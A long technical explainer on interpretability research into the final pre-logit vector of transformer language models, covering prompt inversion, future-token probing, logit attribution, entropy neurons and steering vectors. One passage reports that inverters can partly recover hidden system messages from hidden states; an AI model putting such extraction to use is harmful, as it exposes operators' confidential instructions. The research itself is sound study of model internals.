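The one-step column is the most relevant to what *h* contains, because the other columns combine many vectors. In that column, recovery drops steeply from familiar prompts to unfamiliar ones. An inverter trained on two million instructions can fill gaps in the evidence with wording that is common in instructions. Exact recovery of a quarter of the prompts therefore doesn't mean that *h* contains the full text of a quarter of all prompts in readable form. Even so, the one-step inverter had a token F1 of 68 on the code requests to the chat model, so it recovered most of the words in prompts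 that it rarely got exactly right.

The extra steps help partly because models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompts. In one example, the inverter found the word "afraid" in the prompt only after the model had written "fear". But it also found "felt" after the model had written "have", so the model's output doesn't account for every word the inverter found. Chat models repeat their prompts less than base models do, which is consistent with their lower scores.

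System messages, the hidden instructions that companies put before a user's text, were much harder to recover. The inverter for Llama 2 Chat had a token F1 of 38 and 34 on two collections of them, compared with 89 on ordinary instructions. Nazir and colleagues attribute this to training that discourages models from revealing such messages. The inverter's unfamiliarity with them must also have contributed, because training it further on just 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44.

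An inverter also depends on the model it was trained on. To apply the inverter for Llama 2 7B Chat to Mistral 7B Instruct, the researchers searched for the Llama vector whose output best matched Mistral's on the tokens the two vocabularies share. The inverter had an F1 of only 38 on instructions given to Mistral, whereas another method, which reads ordinary text responses, reached 61. Much of what the inverter had learned about Llama's vectors evidently did not apply to these substitutes.

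### Does every prompt have its own vector?

In theory, the vector nearly always determines the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely lead to different final states at their last token. The distance between the two states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with measure zero. For any two different prompts, one can construct weights that give them different states, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Randomly initialized weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the measure-zero set, and ordinary gradient descent does not move them into it.

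They also compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no two identical. The smallest distance between two states in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last.

The proof assumes exact numbers, but real models round them. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 2¹⁷ tokens, so there are more possible 3,900-token prompts than vectors, and some prompts must produce the same vector. Searches find no such collisions because ordinary prompts are a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

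Vectors can differ and still be hard to decode. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. It recovers one token at a time, trying candidates until one produces the state observed at that position, so it needs the state at every position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a follow-up that searches with gradients, also starts from the last-layer states at all positions. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt exactly and efficiently from the state at the last position alone. The trained inverters that work from that state remain approximate.

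### Reading the tokens to come

*h* is best at predicting the next token, but the token after that is easier to read from the model's middle layers. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) showed this early on in *Future Lens*, using GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers. They transplanted the state at one position into an unrelated run of the model, after a ten-vector prompt trained to bring out the state's contents, and checked whether the model continued as it would have in the original text.

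Accuracy in predicting the token after next peaked at layer 14, at just over 48%. A bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it, had an accuracy of 20%. Accuracy rose with the model's confidence, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. It was no higher for named entities, such as "New York City", than for other text, so names do not explain the successes.

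The decline after layer 14 overstates how much information later layers lose. A state transplanted into the last layer can influence only the next token, because there are no later blocks to carry its information to other positions. The method would fail there even if the state contained the whole next paragraph. Linear maps, which Pal and colleagues also tried, don't have this problem, but they were much less accurate even in the middle layers.

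Newer models don't seem to hold much more about distant tokens in ordinary text. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on every layer of large Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes were no better than guesses based on word frequency. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports inconclusive results from an attempt to predict future last-layer states with small neural networks. General properties of the text to come are easier to decode than its exact words. According to *LARFT* (2026), for instance, a probe at the first generated token can predict the length of the whole response, mainly from about layer 10 onwards.

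### Draft heads

Some systems use hidden states to predict later tokens so that they can generate text faster. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which saves time when the predictions are right. The output follows the same distribution as the large model's own, so the speedup measures how well the draft model predicts.

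The Medusa method attaches several small networks to *h*, and each predicts the token at a different later position. *EAGLE-3* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested Medusa on Vicuna 13B with a set of chat questions. Medusa produced 2.59 tokens per checking pass, compared with 2.27 for a separate draft model with 68 million parameters. Medusa has an advantage because it checks several possible continuations at once, but the result still shows that *h* contains usable information about tokens beyond the next one.

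The sampler picks a token only after *h* has been computed, so no draft head can determine that token from *h* alone. EAGLE, an earlier system by Li and colleagues, therefore also receives the sampled token's embedding. It predicts the next *h* from the previous ones and passes the result through the large model's own unembedding matrix.

EAGLE-3 no longer predicts *h*, and it takes as input a combination of states from a low, a middle and a high layer instead. Li and colleagues justify this by saying that *h* corresponds exactly to the next token's logits and is therefore "inherently limited to the next token". The correspondence is exact if *W* has full rank, but the limitation doesn't follow, because the same logits are enough to reconstruct many prompts, and a prompt contains a lot of information about later text. A better argument is that a small draft head can extract that information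 more easily from earlier layers.

EAGLE-3 was about 1.4 times as fast as its predecessor, EAGLE-2. It also had a new training procedure and about eight times as much training data as the original EAGLE, so we can't attribute the whole speedup to the added layers.

Both designs are still in use. *HAWK* (2026), a draft method for models that process images and text, keeps EAGLE-3's three inputs and chooses the early, middle and late layers by measuring how similar they are. DeepSeek-V3 has a built-in draft module of the type that takes the last layer's states and the embedding of the next token. *LK Losses* (2026) fine-tunes this module without changing its design, and uses EAGLE-3 heads for gpt-oss and Qwen3.

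*Speculative Probing* (2026) trained probes on the internal states of draft heads to monitor the large model. Probes on heads that read only the last layer did better than probes on EAGLE-3 heads. The choice of layers may not be the reason, because the two types of head were attached to different large models, and the last-layer heads were trained together with their model while the EAGLE-3 heads were trained afterwards.

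### Distinctions that don't affect the next token

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, offer an explanation for why information about later text may be missing from the final state. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer can't see the current state but can assign a probability to each one. This list of probabilities, η, is called a belief state. After each token *x*, the observer multiplies η by a matrix that belongs to that token and rescales the result to add up to 1:

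η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η*T*⁽ˣ⁾)

In one of their examples, a process emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 0, 1 knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees 1, 0 can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of a new cycle. Both should give 0 and 1 equal probabilities for the next token. For the token after that, the first observer is certain of a 0, while the second gives 0 a probability of a quarter. A model trained on this process eventually has to distinguish the two cases, but *h* has to produce the same next-token probabilities in both.

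In one experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, in which different belief states lead to different next-token probabilities. They fitted a linear map from the transformer's final residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers, to the correct belief states. The map reproduced the fractal pattern of those states, and the fit was slightly better after the final normalization, at *h*.

A second process, RRXOR, generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. The linear map could not recover these belief states from the final state or any other single layer, but it could from all layers together. Distances between the recovered belief states matched the true distances closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31), so the transformer's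 layers together represented more than its next prediction.

The transformer could have kept the distinctions in *h*. RRXOR has only two tokens, so only one direction of *h* affects the probabilities, and all the others could have held the belief state. In a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, nearly every direction of *h* changes some token's probability. A distinction that is irrelevant to the next token can then remain in *h* only if its effects on the output barely worsen the predictions, for example because they fall mostly on unlikely tokens.

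The RRXOR result is consistent with the theorem that different prompts have different vectors, because two vectors can differ in some small or irregular way that no linear map turns into the right belief state. These experiments used processes with three to five hidden states, and it is unclear how much of the result carries over to natural language, where the belief states would have far more dimensions than the residual stream.

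### Which layers represent meaning best?

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the states from each layer of several models as text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's content. The 32 tasks came from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark and included classifying reviews, grouping papers by subject and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. At least one intermediate layer beat the final layer on nearly every task. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

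The models included the standard transformers Pythia and Llama 3, as well as Mamba, which processes text without attention, and BERT, which learns to fill in missing words. An earlier, smaller study, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), found an advantage of at least 2% in each of three models.

These comparisons use the best of many intermediate layers, chosen after the scores were known, which gives intermediate layers an advantage over the single final layer. That could explain a gap of 2%, but hardly one of 16%. More importantly, the scores measure how easy the information is to use. Some of the tasks compare texts by the distance or angle between their embeddings, and an invertible linear map can change these completely without removing any information. The final layer can therefore score low even if it still encodes the meaning in a less convenient form.

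Skean and colleagues attribute the pattern to training models to predict what comes next. Four kinds of image transformer trained in other ways improved up to their last layer, whereas one trained to predict an image piece by piece was best in the middle. But BERT's intermediate layers also beat its final one, and BERT isn't trained to predict the next word, so next-token training may strengthen the effect but can't be its only cause.

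In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences with the same meaning through four models. The states for the two sentences in a pair were much more alike than those for unrelated sentences, but only in the middle layers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a similar pattern in other work on multilingual models, where the similarity between languages grows until about three quarters of the way through the layers and then declines.

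They also used the logit lens to see which tokens Llama 3's states were closest to as it processed Chinese text. From about layer 17 of 32 until layer 31, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word. Baichuan 2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, showed the reverse when given English text. BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, had no clear intermediate language, although translations were still close together in its middle layers.

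Computer code gave similar results. After a comma in a Python list such as `[1.0, 2.0,` the middle layers of Llama 2 favoured the word "and", which is how an English sentence would continue. The last layers favoured the token that came next in the program. Wu and colleagues checked this at 6,923 commas.

The final state, *h*, is therefore tied to one language and one exact form, because the next token has to be. It is the right vector for predicting which word or symbol will follow, but a middle layer is usually better for finding out what a passage is about, whatever language it is in.

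### Information that the model has but doesn't use

Ma and Rui found a clear example in rhyming couplets of information that a probe can detect but most models don't use. If the first line ends in "fright", for example, the model has to end the second with a rhyme such as "night". A linear probe could often predict the rhyme from the state at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In the largest model of each of the three families, a probe at the line break did markedly better than one at the first word of the new line.

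To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the state at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this made the second line end in the new rhyme up to 63% of the time (the 95% interval is wide, 48% to 78%, because they used only five pairs of couplets). In Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it had almost no effect at any layer, even though the information was readable at the line break. Replacing the state at the rhyme word itself did change the ending in these two models, so they retrieved the rhyme from that word when generating the second line.

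The same caution applies to claims that a model plans ahead. Information about later text can build up without planning, because whatever helps with the current token often helps with later ones too. *ParaScopes* (2025) calls this explanation "breadcrumbs". A stricter test, changing the model's internal states, supports the claim that languages share a representation. When Wu and colleagues used English words to alter middle-layer states while the model was processing another language or type of data, the output changed in the expected way.

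In a standard transformer, *h* itself can affect later text only through the next sampled token. A rhyme or a plan that a probe finds in *h* may have a negligible effect even on that token, because a probe can also read directions of *h* that barely change the logits.

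## Which parts of the network write the vector, and what sets the model's confidence?

The embedding, the MLPs and the attention heads (units that work in parallel inside each attention part) each write part of the pre-logit vector *h* by adding to the residual stream. If the scale of the final normalization is held fixed, a token's logit is the sum of one contribution from each component. In a running model the scale varies, which lets the network adjust its confidence. A component can lengthen the residual stream by writing along a direction that *W* maps to nearly zero, and the normalization then shrinks everything else.

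### Splitting a logit into contributions

Let *r* be the final residual stream, the sum of the component outputs *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on. Let *s* be the scale by which RMSNorm divides *r*. If we fold the normalization's learned weights into *W* and write *w* for a token's row, the token's logit is

*w* · *r* / *s* = *w* · *c*₁ / *s* + *w* · *c*₂ / *s* + …

Each term is one component's direct contribution. LayerNorm's mean subtraction splits in the same way, and its learned offset adds a separate term. Researchers call this direct logit attribution, and *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) is a recent example of its use.

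The terms add up exactly for the given text. But a term does not generally equal the effect of removing that component, because *s* depends on all the components together.

In the two-number toy model, normalization scales every output to the length of (2, 1). If component A writes (3, 0) and component B writes (1, 2), the residual stream is their sum, (4, 2), and normalization divides it by 2.

| Token | From A | From B | Logit | Logit after removing A |
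|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| the | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| ran | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −1 |

A contributes half of the logit for "the", but removing A leaves the probability of "the" at 0.66. The remaining stream, (1, 2), already has the right length, so the normalization divides by 1 instead of 2. This doubles B's contributions and keeps the logit for "the" at 3. With the scale fixed, the probability would fall to 0.47. A's actual effect is to determine whether "cat" or "dog" comes second.

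Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the general formula. If the scale changes from *s* to *s*′, then

change in logit = (*s*/*s*′ − 1) × old logit + (*s*/*s*′) × change in direct contribution

For "the", this is (2 − 1) × 3 + 2 × (−1.5) = 0.

Removing a head usually lowers the scale, because the head's output tends to point partly the same way as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in the last block of Pythia-160M, where only the normalization could respond to the removal. Among the 2% of tokens to which the head contributed most, the scale fell in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and in all cases when they replaced it with zeros. Across several models, the normalization offset about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. That figure is rough, since they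 had to cap the individual percentages at 0 and 100 to get a usable average.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error directly in GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream, recomputed the normalization and compared the result with the attribution. The average error was 49% of the average effect, with a 95% interval of 30% to 66%. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to run with a constant in place of *s*, which makes the attribution exact by construction. These models predicted text almost as well, with a loss only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. (The loss is the average negative log-probability of the token that actually came next.)

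### When later components compensate

Removing a head from an earlier block also changes what the later blocks receive. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that when a single attention layer was removed, another layer often compensated for part of the lost effect. It also reports that late MLPs tend to lower the logit of the most likely token.

Compensation can arise without any backup mechanism. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron (an MLP unit that writes a fixed vector multiplied by its activation) responds by subtracting 0.7. Attribution credits the head with 1, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7. Rushing and Nanda found many such neurons. For one late head in Llama 7B, a single neuron in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of the cases they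 examined, though the neuron responsible varied from prompt to prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent repair is opposition of this kind, already present in the undamaged model.

Some heads behave like backups for others. In GPT-2 Small, three heads copy names in sentences such as "John gave the book to", and earlier research identified eight others as their backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone, which picked out the backups little better than chance (a score of 0.60, where chance is 0.50 and a perfect ranking is 1). Ranking heads by how much that effect grew once the three main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94.

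The size of each kind of compensation depends on the damage. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten GPT-2 XL heads that retrieve information from the context. The model recovered 0.97 logits of the lost margin for the right answer, and 0.51 logits of that came from the remaining heads and MLPs, not counting heads that normally suppress copying. A small effect on removal and a large direct contribution are therefore both weak evidence of how much the model needs a head.

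### Two ways to change confidence

A model is confident when its top logits are far above the rest. Doubling every logit doubles the gaps between them, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. The model can scale up its logits by lengthening *h* along the directions that *W* converts into logits. Because normalization fixes the overall length of *h* (apart from the learned weights), *h* must then shrink in other directions.

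We can show both effects by adding a third entry to the toy vector and a zero to each row of *W*, so that *W* multiplies the new entry by zero. We assume the normalization now gives every output a length of 3.

| Residual stream | *h* | cat | dog | the | ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 2) | 0.244 | 0.090 | 0.662 | 0.004 |
| (4, 2, 2) | (2.45, 1.22, 1.22) | 0.213 | 0.062 | 0.723 | 0.002 |
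| (2, 1, 6) | (0.94, 0.47, 2.81) | 0.296 | 0.185 | 0.473 | 0.045 |

In the second row, a component has doubled the first two entries, which makes the model more confident in "the". However much a component scales up these two entries, the probability of "the" can't exceed 0.75, its value when the third entry is zero.

In the third row, a component has added 4 to the entry that *W* ignores. Direct logit attribution assigns this component a contribution of zero to every token's logit. But the addition makes the residual stream vector longer, so normalization shrinks the first two entries and all the logits fall to 47% of their old values. This has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 2.13, and it leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged.

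### Entropy neurons

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that real models use the second method. They studied the last MLP's "entropy neurons", which earlier work had identified because they write long vectors that hardly affect the logits. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so a confident prediction has low entropy.

A singular value decomposition of *W* splits the space of *h* into *d* perpendicular directions and ranks them by how far a step of length 1 moves the logits. In GPT-2 Small, this movement drops almost to zero for roughly the last dozen of the 768 directions, which agrees well with the 757 dimensions that Carlini and colleagues counted from the model's outputs. Stolfo and colleagues found that the entropy neurons write almost entirely into these last directions.

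They then fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in loss twice, once with the normalization scale recomputed and once with the old scale. For 100 random neurons, the two results were about the same. For the strongest entropy neurons, keeping the old scale removed about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B, where these neurons evidently also change the logits directly.

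One neuron in GPT-2 Small is especially active on repeated text. When a passage of 100 tokens appears a second time, the model can copy it and becomes very confident. Holding the neuron's activation down to its average during the passage's first appearance reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to a further 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron hedges the model's predictions by slightly worsening correct ones and reducing the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

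Baroni and colleagues' models without LayerNorm provide a strong check. Fixing any of the top three entropy neurons at its average value raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm, which uses a constant scale. That version was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.034, up from about 0.019. (The paper prints 0.0019, but the interval it gives is 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues doubt that the disabled neurons explain all of the overconfidence, because the other components also had to adapt to residual-stream vectors of varying length.

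*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) found that in Llama 3 8B these neurons write shorter vectors than other neurons do, so length is not a reliable way to identify them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into learned features, and found several features in the directions that *W* nearly ignores. Some changed the entropy much more than random features did, but others had a negligible effect, so a feature can write into these directions without controlling the model's confidence.

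Tighidet and colleagues also tested whether entropy neurons reduce copying from the prompt. They gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and fixed the neurons' activations at their averages. Among prompts that Phi-1.5 had answered with neither the prompt's answer nor the learned one, 2.5% switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3% when they fixed random neurons. Among prompts it had answered from memory, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. The neurons do have an effect in this model, but it hardly supports the paper's claim that they play a significant role in whether a model answers from context or memory.

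### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues found a second group of neurons that change confidence through directions that *W* does map to the logits. When a model can't predict the next token well, it can reasonably fall back on each token's overall frequency in the training data. In Pythia 410M, less confident predictions were closer to this distribution.

To find neurons that control the distance, they fixed each neuron's activation at its average, then restored the part of the logits that tracks log frequency. For five neurons, this removed much of the effect. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

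Raising the activation of the strongest such neuron brings the prediction closer to the overall token frequencies, but it does so by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model would otherwise overpredict common tokens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a follow-up study of rare tokens, reports that the relevant neurons in Pythia and GPT-2 work together but are scattered through the MLPs, which suggests that this control is not a separate module.

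### What else the weakly read directions do

A model could also use these directions to store information for later blocks without disturbing the next prediction. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) examined the 5% of directions that *W* reads most weakly in LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It found that these directions mainly support attention sinks, although Cancedda had expected them to store information for later blocks.

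An attention head has to distribute a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can see, even when none of them is useful. Heads often put the unneeded weight on the first token, which then acts as a sink. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the MLP in the fourth block writes a very long vector at that token, almost entirely in the weakly read directions. This vector stays there until the last few blocks erase it.

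Cancedda removed the weakly read part of the residual stream after various blocks, and the loss rose sharply. Swapping this part between texts at the same position did not cause the same jump. Every text starts with the same token, which acts as the sink, so the swap changed every position except that one. Keeping the weakest 5% and removing the next-weakest 25% after the thirteenth block raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

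*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) confirms that the extreme values appear abruptly in one layer, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how normalization turns such long vectors into nearly constant ones that heads can easily detect. But a vector may not need to be this long to serve as a sink. In Baroni and colleagues' GPT-2 without LayerNorm, the first token's vector was no longer unusually long, yet 45% of heads still used it as a sink, compared with 55% in the original.

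### Weakly read does not mean unimportant

Removing these directions in the middle of the network is harmful because it disrupts attention sinks. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) shows that the same directions also matter at *h* itself, and not only through the scale, even though there is no attention left to disrupt at that point.

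Xu tested ten Pythia, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each text, Xu took the part of the final state in the 5% most weakly read directions and replaced it with its average, keeping the scale fixed. Compared with random changes of the same length, these replacements moved the logits less but changed the probabilities several times as much, as measured by KL divergence (3.5 and 4.1 times as much in the two Qwen3 models). Across the ten models, the replacements changed the most probable token in 25% to 48% of texts, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes.

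This is because a singular value gives equal weight to every token in the vocabulary. If a model is evenly split between "cup" and "glass", adding 0.5 to one logit and subtracting 0.5 from the other makes the split 73 to 27. The same change to two tokens with negligible probability has almost no effect on the prediction. Xu found that the difference between the two leading candidates lies disproportionately in the weakly read directions.

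In the median text, these changes raised the loss about as much as random changes did. Most of the average excess over random changes came from the worst-affected tenth of texts. Removing the most strongly read 5% of directions did at least as much damage in nine of the ten models, so the weak directions are important relative to their effect on the logits, but not the most important overall.

*W* does not truly ignore most of these directions either. Among Xu's models, only the two Qwen3 models had directions with almost no effect on the logits, and only two or three each. *HARP* (2025), which presents a method for detecting hallucinations, treats the weakly read part of the state as a "reasoning subspace" that the unembedding filters out, and reports that removing it largely preserves the ranking of the top tokens. When Xu removed the same part from Llama 3.1 8B, the top token stayed first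 in only 47% of texts, compared with 68% for random removals of equal length. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, but Xu's result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the unembedding filters this part out.

Xu's findings are compatible with entropy neurons, because the same direction can affect the prediction directly and through the scale. When Xu let the scale change, the weakly read changes still had a larger effect than random ones.

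### Adding a vector before or after the normalization

A vector also changes the model's confidence differently depending on whether it is added before or after the final normalization. In the three-number example, *h* and the residual stream are both (2, 1, 2), so any difference comes from the normalization alone.

| Added vector | Probability of "the", added before | Probability of "the", added after |
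|---|---|---|
| None | 0.662 | 0.662 |
| (0, 0, 4) | 0.473 | 0.662 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.723 | 0.867 |
| (2, 1, 2) | 0.662 | 0.867 |

Adding the vector (0, 0, 4) before the normalization lowers confidence, but adding it afterwards has no effect. The vector (2, 1, 2) points the same way as the stream, so the normalization cancels the extra length if the vector is added first. Adding it after the normalization doubles all the logits.

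An addition after the normalization can also move the logits off the ellipse that Finlayson and colleagues describe, producing a confidence that the unmodified model could not reach. SLOT's vector can therefore sharpen a prediction just by lengthening *h*, whereas the last-layer vectors of Sinii and colleagues can sharpen one only by changing the stream's direction.

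## What does adding a vector to it do to the output?

Adding a vector *u* to the pre-logit vector *h* changes each token's logit by an amount that can be calculated from *u* and the unembedding matrix *W*. These changes and the old next-token probabilities determine the new probabilities exactly. The effect on a whole response is much harder to predict, because changing one token changes the text the model uses to predict every later token.

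### The logit shift

When the experimenter adds *u* after the final normalization, only the multiplication by *W* remains, and it distributes over the sum:

*W*(*h* + *u*) = *Wh* + *Wu*

The first term is the original logits. The second is the logit shift, which *SLOT* calls the "Logit Modulation Vector", and it doesn't depend on the text. If Δᵢ is token *i*'s entry in *Wu*, the softmax gives

*p*′ᵢ = *p*ᵢ exp(Δᵢ) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ exp(Δⱼ)

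Adding a vector *u* to the pre-logit vector multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of the shift in its logit, and the softmax divides the results by their total so they add up to 1.

Suppose an experimenter wants the toy model to write "dog" more often. The row of *W* for "dog" is (0, 1), so the obvious vector to add is *u* = (0, 1).

| Token | Old logit | Shift | New logit | Old probability | New probability |
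|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.090 | 0.106 |
| the | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.662 | 0.785 |
| ran | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The row for "the", (1, 1), also has a 1 in the second place, so "the" gets the same shift as "dog". Both become 19% more likely (exp(1) is 2.72, and dividing by the total of 2.29 gives 1.19). But "the" started from a much higher probability, so its probability rises by 0.123, while that of "dog" rises by only 0.017. Greedy decoding would choose "the" with or without the vector.

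Adding a longer vector in the same direction, (0, 1), wouldn't help much. The ratio between the probabilities of "the" and "dog" stays the same, so "dog" can't exceed 0.119 no matter how long the vector is. Adding (−1, 1) raises "dog" more, to 0.242, and leaves "the" at about 0.66, but it also cuts "cat" to 0.089 and nearly triples the small probability of "ran".

Temperature divides the shift from *u* along with the logits, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles it. Gemma 4's soft cap reduces the shift, most strongly for logits that are already near the cap's limits.

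The identity fails if the experimenter adds the vector before the final normalization. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses the case of a vector *v*, multiplied by a strength α, that enters the residual stream at an earlier block. The final residual stream is then

(stream at that block) + α*v* + *R*(α)

where *R*(α) is everything that the later blocks write in response. Those blocks normalize their input, so *R*(α) stays within a fixed bound however large α becomes. At very high strength α*v* therefore dominates the sum, and the final normalization keeps little more than its direction. The prediction approaches one fixed distribution, whatever the text was about.

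In the toy model, adding the vector (0, *c*) with a very large *c* just before the normalization turns *h* into about (0, 2.24). "Dog" and "the" then each get a probability of 0.45 after any text. Adding the same vector after the normalization leaves the first entry of *h* unchanged, and that entry still determines the relative probabilities of "dog" and "the".

### Comparison with a logit bias

Some APIs let users change the logits directly. The *Create chat completion* page of OpenAI's API reference describes a `logit_bias` setting, which lets users give chosen tokens a bias from −100 to 100. The system adds these biases to the logits before sampling. A bias between −1 and 1 makes a token somewhat more or less likely, while −100 should ban it and 100 should force it. Not every model supports the setting, and Microsoft's Azure documentation has listed it as unavailable for reasoning models.

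Adding a bias of 1 to the logit of "dog" alone raises its probability from 0.090 to 0.211 and lowers the other three by the same proportion, which takes "the" down to 0.574. No vector *u* can do this in the toy model. Adding *u* = (*u*₁, *u*₂) shifts the logits of "cat", "dog", "the" and "ran" by *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₁ + *u*₂ and −*u*₁. Giving "cat" and "ran" the same shift requires *u*₁ = 0, and then "the" gets the same shift as "dog".

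A real model has the same restriction on a larger scale. In Qwen3.5 4B, an experimenter could freely choose the shifts of 2,560 tokens whose rows in *W* are linearly independent, but that choice would fix the shifts for the other 245,760 rows. A logit bias can shift each token independently, so it can reproduce the effect of adding any *u* by using the entries of *Wu* as the biases, if the API accepts a list that long.

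*u* has the advantage of being compact. One vector can raise the logits of hundreds of related tokens if their unembedding rows point in a similar direction, and an optimizer has to adjust only a few thousand numbers.

### How far the prediction moves

KL divergence measures the size of the change. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, give an exact formula for a single token:

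KL(new, old) = (average shift under the new probabilities) − log Σⱼ *p*ⱼ exp(Δⱼ)

For *u* = (0, 1) in the toy model this is 0.89175 − 0.82942, or about 0.062.

A simpler approximation shows what makes a vector costly. Imagine increasing the intervention gradually from zero to *u*, and let *t* be the fraction added so far. At each point the shift Δ has some variance across tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities at that point. The proof by Entesari and colleagues shows that

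KL(new, old) = ∫₀¹ *t* Var*ₜ*(Δ) d*t*

If *u* is small, the probabilities hardly change along the way and the variance stays close to its initial value. The integral is then about half that value:

KL(new, old) ≈ ½ Var(Δ) = ½ *u*ᵀ*Fu*

Here *F* = *W*ᵀ(diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ)*W* is the Fisher information matrix, where diag(*p*) is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities. *F* is also the covariance matrix of the rows of *W* when we draw tokens with the model's probabilities.

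In the toy model, adding (0, 1) raises the logits of "dog" and "the" by 1 and leaves those of the other two words unchanged. "Dog" and "the" have a combined probability of 0.7519, so the variance of the shift is 0.7519 × 0.2481 = 0.1865 and the estimated KL divergence is half that, 0.093. The table compares the estimate with the true value for this and four other vectors.

| *u* | Estimate | True KL divergence |
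|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.1) | 0.00093 | 0.00090 |
| (0, 1) | 0.093 | 0.062 |
| (0, 10) | 9.3 | 0.285 |
| (1, 0) | 0.049 | 0.026 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.049 | 0.094 |

The estimate is good for the smallest vector and too high by half for (0, 1). As "dog" and "the" gain probability, less is left for tokens whose shifts differ from theirs, so the variance falls. Once these two words have nearly all the probability, adding more of the same vector barely changes the distribution, but the estimate keeps growing with the square of the vector's length.

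The estimate can also be too low. It is the same for *u* and −*u*, but the true divergence for (−1, 0) is more than three times that for (1, 0), because (−1, 0) moves probability from likely words to unlikely ones. Entesari and colleagues note that either the estimate or the true divergence can be the larger. They prove that both are at most half the squared length of *Wu*, but this limit is often far above both, as it is for (0, 1), where the limit is 1.

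The variance interpretation explains why a vector's length is a poor guide to its effect. Adding the same amount to every logit has zero variance and leaves the output probabilities unchanged. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99, lowering that token's logit by 1 relative to all the others has a variance of only about 0.01, so the same *u* can have a small effect at one position and a large effect at the next. A vector has a large effect when it changes the logits of plausible tokens by different amounts, as Xu's changes in the weakly read directions tended to do.

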